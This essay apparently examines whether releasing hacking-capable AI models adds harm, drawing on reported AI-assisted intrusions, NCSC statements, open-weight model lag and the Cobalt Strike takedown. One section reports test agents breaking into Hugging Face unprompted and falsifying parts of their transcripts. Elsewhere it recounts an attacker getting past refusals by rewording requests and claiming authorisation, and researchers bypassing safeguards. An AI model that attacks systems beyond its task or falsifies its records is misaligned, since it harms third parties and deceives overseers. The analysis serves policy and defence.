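OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill that the attacker seemed to lack. His short prompts are weak evidence that he lacked skill, since an expert who trusted the agent might type the same thing. His carelessness is better evidence. He asked Claude to edit his résumé, which included his full name and location, and he later confirmed his home internet address to the agent while looking into a suspected break-in on one of his own machines. A skilled hacker can still be bad at hiding his identity,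 but few experienced criminals would make either mistake.

RAND's second study left open whether a real novice could use an agent to get the same results as its researchers. This case suggests that some people with little skill can break into real companies, even with models that were at least a generation behind the best available (Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex). It doesn't give a success rate, because we don't know how many companies he attacked without getting in.

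With only Metasploit, someone at his level would probably have gotten stuck much earlier. He would have had to choose a module for each target and find another approach when none fit. Claude did that work for him at one company after another. His case is the best evidence from a real attack for the first claimed difference, that a model supplies expert labor rather than one fixed technique.

He probably didn't pay for much of that work either. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer who used it for website design and other harmless projects, and his files contained more stolen copies. If Anthropic had looked up the developer's account, it would have found months of ordinary programming.

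### Spies, criminals and scale

In November 2025, Anthropic described a much more capable group using the same agent, Claude Code. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers directed the agent at roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic said the attackers had used the AI to carry out the attacks, not only to get advice.

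Only Anthropic could see the sessions on its servers, and it didn't publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other investigators use to look for the same intruder. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, says independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account for this reason. Their criticism was fair at the time. The OALABS logs document an agent doing the same kind of work and don't depend on Anthropic's word, so they make the general claim much easier to believe, though they don't confirm that this campaign happened as Anthropic described it.

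A state-sponsored group could presumably have broken into any of these targets by hand. It would have had nearly all the techniques without Claude, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, so on the first premise of the precedent argument it gained almost nothing from the model. But it plausibly gained the labor to attack about 30 organizations in one campaign.

Anthropic has since seen similar operations by people with far fewer resources. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes campaigns against multiple victims by a politically motivated hacker, several individual criminals and a state espionage operator. Anthropic estimates that each campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Investigators can therefore no longer infer much from an attack's sophistication about who is behind it. Turla had already used Metasploit to look like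 an ordinary criminal, and AI agents now also let ordinary criminals carry out attacks that look like a state group's.

Security companies report comparable cases. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organizations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Johnson's (2026) *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reports that CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI agents make decisions. In one of CrowdStrike's cases, an attacker gave a model the name of a healthcare organization in Argentina and asked it to find a way in, without saying which services to examine or how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, a common mistake that lets an outsider send commands to a website's database. Both companies sell protection against such attacks and have little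 reason to publicize failed attempts.

Some of the scale in these reports would have been possible without AI. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another server that an attacker left exposed. Its operator scanned millions of targets for one known flaw, React2Shell, and used it to break in more than 900 times, with Claude Code and a second agent program helping to run the operation. Criminals could scan the internet for a single flaw long before language models existed, and a patch for that flaw stops the whole operation. AI may have mattered more after the break-ins, when the operator sorted through the access and checked the stolen data. This takes a lot of time with hundreds of victims, but it is unclear how much of it the agents did.

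These attackers mostly used known flaws or familiar kinds of mistakes. In May 2026, Google reported an exception, an AI-built exploit for a previously unknown flaw. That case shows that attackers can use AI this way, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

### A rise in attacks

Software makers began issuing patches at record rates in the summer of 2026. In September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Britain's NCSC published its annual review on November 3, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. But experts had still not observed exploitation rising with the number of discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

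Three weeks later, on November 24, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors were reporting incidents, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems.

The two November statements look contradictory, because a rise that began in September should have been visible by November 3. Delay probably explains part of the difference. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is part of an annual review covering only the year to August 31, and victims can take weeks to notice and report a break-in. The statements also concern different things. The first, which is Martin's paraphrase, not a quotation from the agency, compared exploitation with the surge in discovered flaws. The second counted attacks that used AI, which did not need newly discovered flaws.

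The attackers used what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools. The model chooses which tool to use at each stage of an attack and changes its plan as results come in. Artex, which its developers intended for authorized security testing, has attracted the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

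### More attacks with old techniques

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that the tools the agents ran gave a typical attacker no new capability. The first premise of the precedent argument, that attackers already have an equivalent, held almost perfectly here, but attacks still rose.

According to the NCSC, attackers could now work faster, more persistently and at lower cost. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the agency's comparison of an AI agent with a human attacker. An agent can go from discovering a weakness to exploiting it in minutes. It tries every password and entry point it finds, and after each failure it reads the error message to improve its next attempt. A skilled person could do all of this, but would get tired or bored, or would have a more valuable target.

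The expert crews in the invented example of added harm gained in the same way. The NCSC gave no figures, so nobody can say whether the real increase was nearly as large as theirs. But the fact that there was an increase is enough to make the first premise, "Attackers already have this," unreliable as a test. The premise can be true of every technique a model uses and still leave out most of the harm if attackers were short of labor.

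The statement supports Saxe's view that most attackers don't need new exploits, but it weakens the inference that a hacking model adds little to what they do.

The weaknesses Faisal lists are all of well-known types: passwords and keys that programmers accidentally left in stored code, default passwords, missing login checks and misconfigured systems. But until somebody looks, nobody may know that a particular company has made one of these mistakes. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years and that an agent can find in minutes. Metasploit has no module for one company's forgotten key. An agent that finds it is doing a modest version of what Mythos Preview did in OpenBSD, against a much easier target.

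This also affects how well patches work. Microsoft's single patch for BlueKeep protected every machine that received it, but no software maker can patch a password that a customer left in the wrong place, so each organization has to find and correct its own mistakes. The NCSC thinks that established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. That is encouraging, but organizations had known about that practice for years without fully adopting it. Hasty patching can also cause problems. Johnson notes that US policymakers were dealing with outages that seemed to come partly from widespread patching of flaws found with AI.

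The evidence on signatures is mixed. The frameworks are easy to detect at present because they generate a lot of traffic and touch everything they find. Defenders can watch for very rapid retries, whatever tool is making them. But the NCSC warns that future frameworks might be stealthier, and analysts who spoke to Johnson have seen attackers increasingly build new malware for each target. Litvak's signatures worked because many attackers copied the same public code. If each attack uses new code, such signatures will catch fewer attackers, although behavior-based detection could still work.

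Artex and the other frameworks are offensive security tools, which attackers combined with what the NCSC describes as cheap, capable open models or access from illegal resellers. The rise could therefore be evidence about publishing attack tools as much as about releasing models. These frameworks can't do much without a capable model, whereas the OALABS attacker broke into 14 companies with a general-purpose programming agent, and OALABS mentions no special framework. That suggests the model contributes more, but nobody has separated the two effects.

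The autumn attacks probably also understate how much the best models would help attackers. On December 1, after the two Astra models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range, the NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports. The attackers the NCSC had described a week earlier were mostly using cheaper models.

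Defenders may still come out ahead in the long run. The NCSC says in its annual review that they keep a structural advantage because they own the systems under attack and can change them, but that they must invest to realize it. The British government tested AI on its own networks in a project named DROMOS and found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the brush that makes such fires dangerous. On this view, which is plausible, the damage would come first, but it would force organizations to make repairs they had put off, and the survivors would be safer.

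### What the totals leave out

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. By November 17, 2026, it listed 289 since the start of 2023.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some or all of the work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
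| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In the remaining attacks, the AI only assisted a person, for example by writing code. The growing share is more informative than the growing total. Journalists and security companies have become much more interested in AI, which would increase the number of reports even if nothing else changed, but wouldn't so obviously change what the AI did in each reported attack. The site carries a warning that it counts what people noticed and wrote up. It grades the evidence as confirmed in about half of the cases, and only about a fifth have reports from two or more independent publishers.

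Investigators often have to infer from code style or the speed of an intrusion that an attacker used AI. They get direct evidence mainly when a provider checks its own records or an attacker is careless. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examines prompt logs that attackers left on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The logs included attackers of all skill levels, most of whom used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The prevalence of closed models may reflect the study's method more than attackers' preferences, because those programs mostly run hosted models. Check Point found forum users advising each other to run open-weight models privately to avoid monitoring, and people who follow that advice are less likely to appear in such a sample. Careful attackers of any kind are probably missing too.

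Governments have a broader view but still depend largely on what victims tell them. According to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the agency's formal assessments also draw on classified intelligence. But the November 24 announcement describes incidents that organizations reported, so it leaves out victims who never noticed a break-in or did not report it.

The NCSC's announcement and the website's totals both suggest that AI-assisted attacks rose in 2026. Neither is conclusive, but both are newer than Saxe's observation in June that no flood of breaches had followed the arrival of hacking models.

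### A break-in that nobody ordered

A published exploit does nothing until somebody runs it, and then it attacks the target the user entered. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym when the agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

METR (2026) investigated the break-in, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a summary of the findings. The attack grew out of projects the agents had been cooperating on. Together they reached goals that none could have reached alone, and some ran experiments that helped the group but put their own task at risk. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

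METR had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages to work from, but the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, so the broad account is probably accurate even if some details are wrong.

A worm such as WannaCry spreads to computers that its makers never individually chose, but it can only repeat the technique they wrote into it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, selected a target and worked out how to get in. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

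The break-in happened during a developer's own test, so withholding the model from the public would not have prevented it. Release still adds risk because far more people would run such agents, and many of those people would have trouble noticing that an agent had left its assigned target.

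## Whether attackers already have equal models

The first premise of the precedent argument, that attackers already have an equivalent, is fairly clear when the release is an exploit. Either somebody outside Rapid7 could already break into a computer through BlueKeep, or nobody could. When people make the same claim about an AI model, they may mean any of four things:

- Attackers have the same model.
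- Attackers have a model that is nearly as good.
- Attackers will have an equal model within months.
- Attackers do not need such a model.

Each of these can be true of government hackers and false of novices, or the other way round.

### They have the same model

Attackers of all kinds use the hosted models that companies sell to the public. The man who broke into 14 companies used Claude, and so did the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in 2025. But they had to get past Claude's safeguards, and the provider could see what they did.

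It is unclear how much the safeguards hinder attackers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested simple ways of getting around them. These worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and never on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in that comparison. The man who attacked the 14 companies told the models that he was doing an authorized test. When they flagged a request, according to Uren, he reworded it less aggressively and repeated that he had permission, which always worked. He was using older models, so both accounts could be right.

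Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the general public, so an attacker would have had to steal it or misuse a partner's access. A government might manage that, or have an undisclosed model of its own. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works in cyber defense, mentions in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that suspected Chinese hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. This is some evidence that states can use capable models, but it isn't evidence that they had one as good as Mythos Preview.

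The claim that attackers already have an equal model becomes true of an open-weight model on the day it is released. Anyone with suitable hardware has been able to run GLM-5.3 since Z.ai published it. That access can't have justified Z.ai's decision to release the model, because the release created it. It does support the next developer's case for release, since another open-weight model that was no better than GLM-5.3 and no cheaper to run would give attackers very little.

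### They have one nearly as good

The security startup AISLE published the best-known evidence for this version of the claim within two days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, reported that small, cheap models could reproduce much of the analysis behind the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

AISLE cut out the function that contained the flaw, so the models did not search whole programs. It gave them some background, such as which values came from the network, and asked for a security assessment in a single request. Some prompts hinted at what kind of mistake to consider. The models had no tools and couldn't run the code.

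AISLE tested eight models, and all of them detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of the eight fully reconstructed it. Another, Qwen3 32B, had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but classified the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort calls this kind of ability "jagged", meaning that a model can do very well at one security task and very badly at another.

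Recognizing a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a large program. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw. A follow-up test supports the comparison. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort gave the flawed and repaired versions to more models. Six models assessed the repaired function three times each and wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs.

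False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. Suppose that a share b of a program's functions contain a flaw, and that a model flags a share s of the flawed functions and a share f of the safe ones. The share of its reports that are correct is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

If 10 functions in 10,000 are flawed, and the model flags all 10 along with two thirds of the safe ones, it produces 6,670 reports, of which one in 667 is correct. At this error rate, nobody could use the results, even if Fort is right that many cheap models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

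A real search would go better than this test. The repaired function looks almost identical to the flawed one, so models are more likely to flag it wrongly than they are ordinary code. One of the six models, GPT-OSS-120b, made no mistakes on it. A search system can also check many reports by trying to crash the program. Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model, and acknowledges that the tests used isolated code and probably overstate how well the models would do on their own.

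AISLE's models also didn't write a working exploit. Mythos Preview had to deliver more than 1,000 bytes of attack code through a flaw that let in only about 300 at a time, so it split the code across 15 requests. When Fort described this constraint to the small models, none of them proposed that solution. Several suggested other workarounds, which AISLE did not test.

AISLE's own search system is better evidence that others can find flaws about as well as Mythos Preview. It searches real software, and Fort says its best results came from models made by companies other than Anthropic. Fort writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE and Anthropic each had three published flaws in FreeBSD during the same release cycle. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, he says AISLE found six confirmed, previously unknown flaws in curl after the Mythos scan had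 found one. Fort picked these comparisons and has a product to sell, but outsiders can check the published flaws.

AISLE had been running its system since mid-2025 and had built a lot of security expertise into it. A government or a rich criminal group could hire people to build a similar system. Novices, who could not, benefit most from a model that doesn't need one.

Fort accepts that writing exploits may depend more on having a leading model. Tests of open-weight models in the summer of 2026 support this. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets toward a complete exploit for each of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it in their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi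 K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, could not use any of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so with 20 on average.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June | 24% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 54.4% |
| Mythos 5 (closed) | June | 78.0% |

The government institutes measured the first two scores. Z.ai published the other two, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports, and Z.ai may have tested under different conditions. Even so, open-weight models clearly improved a lot in one summer.

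By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 on CyberGym (84.5% against 83.8%), which mostly involves reproducing known flaws. It was still well behind at building exploits, which attackers need and defenders can often do without. So in August 2026, "nearly as good" described open-weight models' ability to find flaws better than their ability to exploit them.

### They will have one within months

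In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The July range is wide because the lag depends on the test. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from February, but on simulated networks it only matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

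The lag also depends on how reliable a model has to be. Kimi K3 took over the simulated company network The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. On average, it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the closed models. Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was much more dependable over long attacks than GLM-5.2, but its attempts to find flaws did not lead to an attack that Irregular could confirm.

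The latest estimate is from Epoch AI. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry identifies GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same result in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23, writing that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. That was late March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can, but put the gap at five months. Their shorter figure probably reflects GLM-5.3's release date, since two more months passed without a better open-weight model.

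Developers partly control these intervals. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's files for two weeks to finish safety work. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose files it planned to publish. Removing an ability from a model is a stronger measure than adding safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. But as CAISI noted of GLM-5.2, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around even robust safeguards.

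Uren concludes from this trend that the debate about restricting Mythos is moot. Moonshot released Kimi 2.5 in January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5, and an independent evaluation found it competitive on structured hacking tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren thinks that by June the man who attacked 14 companies could have done the same with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a personal computer. Governments should therefore prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their own computer, and focus on securing networks instead of restricting models.

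Uren was right about the trend. GLM-5.3 came out within about two months of the article. But Uren also wrote that nobody could yet ask an open-weight model to carry out a fully automated attack, and that these models mainly made experts faster. So in June the argument was much stronger for experts than for novices. The conclusion "moot" also follows only if a delay of several months doesn't help defenders.

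### What a lag of six months is worth

If open-weight models improve at the rate AISI measured for hacking, their six-month lag means that the longest tasks an attacker can give them are less than half as long as the longest the best closed models can do.

The difference can also be all or nothing, as it was between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network. GPT-6 Astra was available by October 2026, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive in the spring of 2027 if the lag is six or seven months. A company with a network like Zero Energy has until about then to fix it, although attackers who can get around OpenAI's safeguards can already use GPT-6 Astra.

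Whether that is long enough depends on how fast defenders work. In Landolt and colleagues' game, defenders with Mythos Preview need about 19 weeks to find a flaw and get the patch onto users' machines, well under a lag of 26 to 30 weeks. The best head start in the game is 24 weeks, close to the lag Epoch AI measured.

Real defenders have been slower, mostly because they have far more than three flaws to deal with. Fasano and colleagues credit the early access program for Mythos Preview with finding more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, but those flaws remain exploitable until they are patched. In the part of this work that Anthropic tracks publicly, maintainers of open-source software had patched only about an eighth of the reported flaws by early November, about two months after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. Some of those reports were recent, so the proportion will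 rise, but most of the reported flaws were still unpatched after the head start ended.

A patch can also help attackers before it reaches users. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before they ship them, and an attacker can study a security fix to work out what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build an exploit this way. The model had up to 48 hours for each of six Firefox versions, with only the information available when that version came out. It succeeded every time, for about $1,000 per version. Visiting the resulting web page in Firefox would have been enough to send the attacker a file from the user's computer.

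These experiments would be expensive for a beginner to copy. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. They spent about another $100,000 on Chrome, where GLM-5.3 failed. An organized criminal group could afford all of this and could reuse the setup for each new version.

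If defenders use their head start with a closed model to find flaws, but the public fixes take weeks to reach users, an attacker with an older open-weight model can use those fixes as a guide. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome both now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took only 12 hours.

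Only defenders with access to the better model get the full benefit of the lag. Z.ai made this complaint when it released GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Defenders without access benefit indirectly when a company with access patches software they also use, but they get no help with old passwords and misconfigured servers on their own networks.

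### They do not need one

The first three versions of the claim assume that a better model would help attackers. Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, doubts that it would help most of them. People break into computers to get money or secrets, and they choose the easiest method that works, usually an email that tricks somebody, a stolen password or a known flaw that the victim hasn't patched. Since a shortage of unknown flaws doesn't hold these attackers back, Saxe argues, a model that finds more such flaws will not cause an explosion of attacks.

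Saxe supports this with three earlier predictions. People expected large increases in manipulative messages from convincing chatbots, telephone fraud using artificial voices, and misinformation from deepfakes. All three technologies became cheap and easy to use, but Saxe saw much less abuse than predicted. Using a new exploit against a real target takes more skill than using any of these, so Saxe expected attackers to adopt new exploits even more slowly.

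One reader disputed the examples, pointing out that losses reported to the FBI's internet crime center rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. That is a large increase, averaging about 38% a year. But losses were already growing before criminals had capable chatbots, so AI can't be responsible for all of the increase. Neither the figures nor Saxe's impression that there was little abuse shows how much the new technologies caused.

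The attacks reported since then fit the first half of Saxe's argument very well. In September 2026, Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, still saw no increase in the use of unknown flaws, and guessed that attackers had enough to exploit in flaws that had been public for years.

The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November, which happened without new exploits, is a problem for the second half. Sanabria had allowed for this, writing that criminals avoid extra work but would quickly adopt an AI that did the whole job for them.

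Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made a prediction similar to Saxe's and then partly withdrew it. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" described the expensive and turbulent period ahead.

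Lambert's caution seems right. A month was too short to judge, since criminals have to build tools around a model and victims are slow to report break-ins. But as Lambert notes, a rush of newly disclosed flaws doesn't mean that many attacks are succeeding. An attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the malicious page. The increase the NCSC reported also began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and some of the attackers used cheap open models, but nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 in particular was responsible.

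Saxe had described a different danger months earlier, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written just after GLM-5.2 came out in June. Saxe argued that no single task holds most attackers back, but that a private AI agent able to help with many tasks could transform what they do. Before then, criminals who wanted a good agent had to use a hosted model and risk exposing their methods and targets in the provider's logs. Saxe estimated that they could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight H200 data-center chips. That is too much hardware for most novices, but Saxe expected a black market to emerge that would rent them access.

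Saxe claimed that attackers didn't need more exploits, not that AI would make no difference to them. That claim remains true of most criminals. It is less true of governments, which go after particular well-defended targets and sometimes need a flaw that nobody has patched. Saxe proposed asking which groups of attackers a new model would help and how much more they would accomplish. The second question is the important one, and the premise that attackers already have an equivalent model does not address it.

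### Having a technique and having the labor to use it

"They already have it" was a good argument for publishing exploits, because an attacker who has a working BlueKeep exploit gains nothing from a second one. The attacker can use the exploit any number of times and is limited by the work around it, such as choosing targets, adapting to each network and sorting through stolen files. Publishing another copy doesn't help with that work.

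A model does some of an attacker's work, so its price affects how much the attacker can do. AISI compared the cost of Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with $1,000 could have run 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5, or about 3,570 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and was no better at hacking.

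DeepSeek V4-Pro gave this attacker about 45 times as much labor for the same money, with no provider who had to see the logs. By the test that people apply to exploits, it gave them nothing, because a model that could do all of those tasks was already on sale. The comparison uses advertised prices for tasks that were easy for both models, and an attacker also has to pay for servers and avoid the police. But the example shows that a model no better than the ones attackers already use can still add harm if it is much cheaper or more private.

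How much this matters depends on the attacker. A government agency can already pay skilled staff to attack the targets it cares about most, so extra labor mainly lets it attack less important ones. Organized criminals probably gain more, because they know how to make money from a break-in and have many more possible victims than their experts have time for. Novices lacked technique as well as labor. They had no equivalent to published exploits or models until somebody released one they could use.

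## What can be undone after release, and what restriction costs defenders

In 2021, criminals used a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike to attack Ireland's health service. By the time they demanded a ransom, they had taken over more than 80% of its computer systems and forced an organization of over 100,000 people offline. According to Microsoft, hackers used pirated copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years.

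Microsoft and others then tried to stop criminals from using Cobalt Strike. Their campaign is relevant to the fourth claimed difference, that a patch can neutralize a published exploit but not a model. No patch can neutralize Cobalt Strike either, so the campaign is evidence of what other remedies can achieve.

### Taking Cobalt Strike away from criminals

By early April 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC had obtained a court order that let them seize internet domains criminals were using with Cobalt Strike, according to SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023). Fortra sells the tool, and Health-ISAC is a group through which healthcare organizations share information about threats. Cobalt Strike's Beacon payload runs on a victim's machine and takes instructions from a server that the attacker controls. Cutting off that server also cuts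 the attacker off from the victim, though the attacker still has a working copy of the program.

Microsoft had previously targeted the servers behind particular families of malware. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes the new operation as larger and more complex because it targeted illegal copies of a legitimate product.

Fortra says the number of unauthorized copies observed in use fell by 80% over two years. The partners seized more than 200 domains and reduced the average time between detection and takedown to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. In July 2024, an international police operation gave internet companies in 27 countries a list of 690 addresses linked to criminal use, and 593 of them went offline.

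Fortra has an interest in these results, and it can count only the copies that somebody observes. Some criminals may have hidden their servers better or switched to another tool, so attacks probably fell by less than 80%. Still, the effect was large for a program that criminals had already copied widely, and the partners achieved it without taking the tool away from paying customers.

Their legal case was that the criminals' copies were unlicensed. Nobody could make that argument about a criminal's copy of Metasploit, because Rapid7 gives Metasploit away, but the police can still act against the crime.

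### Switching off a hosted model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and only a few trusted organizations could use it. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code to demonstrate an exploit.

After the US government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter on June 12 ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls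 on a particular frontier AI model.

Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all customers by the next day. By contrast, Fortra and its partners took two years to remove 80% of the pirated copies they could see.

Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the decision and said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic.

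During those weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass the safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

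The classifier is the closest thing a hosted model has to a patch. Anthropic installed it on its own servers, so it applied to every user immediately, whereas about a million exposed machines still lacked the BlueKeep patch almost four months after Microsoft released it. But Anthropic built the classifier in response to one technique, and attackers can look for others. Anthropic expects somebody to eventually find a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

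The shutdown probably did not protect anyone. Anthropic says that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration exploit as Fable 5. One of them was Kimi K2.7, which remained free to download throughout the shutdown. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, although it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. If the finding is right, the order removed an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Withdrawing a hosted model helps most before an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken about six or seven months.

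Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system for bypasses of this kind. Its first criterion is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. This is Shevlane and Dafoe's counterfactual possession, applied to how urgently a company should respond. The other three criteria are how many kinds of attack the bypass allows, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily people could discover the technique.

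A provider can also cut off individual customers, if it can tell who is misusing the model. Attackers who used hosted models had to keep creating fake accounts and coaxing the model to help, and as Saxe pointed out in the essay on GLM-5.2, the provider's logs could expose them later. Metasploit's makers get no such logs from people who download it, and couldn't disable their copies even if they did.

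Saxe thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents. Logs helped Anthropic catch the state-sponsored campaign in 2025. But the man who broke into 14 companies continued over a long series of sessions and had several stolen copies of Claude Code, so losing one account might not have stopped him. A provider also cannot undo a break-in or take back an exploit its model has already written.

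### Why nobody can recall open weights

According to fdaudens in *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license. That license lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the files. Z.ai could delete its own copy, but copies on other people's computers would remain. Z.ai also couldn't accuse those people of piracy, as Fortra can, because the license permits their use.

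Publishing a safer version of a model doesn't remove the risk from the earlier one, since nobody has to switch. Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but anyone who has downloaded the earlier Kimi K3 can keep using it.

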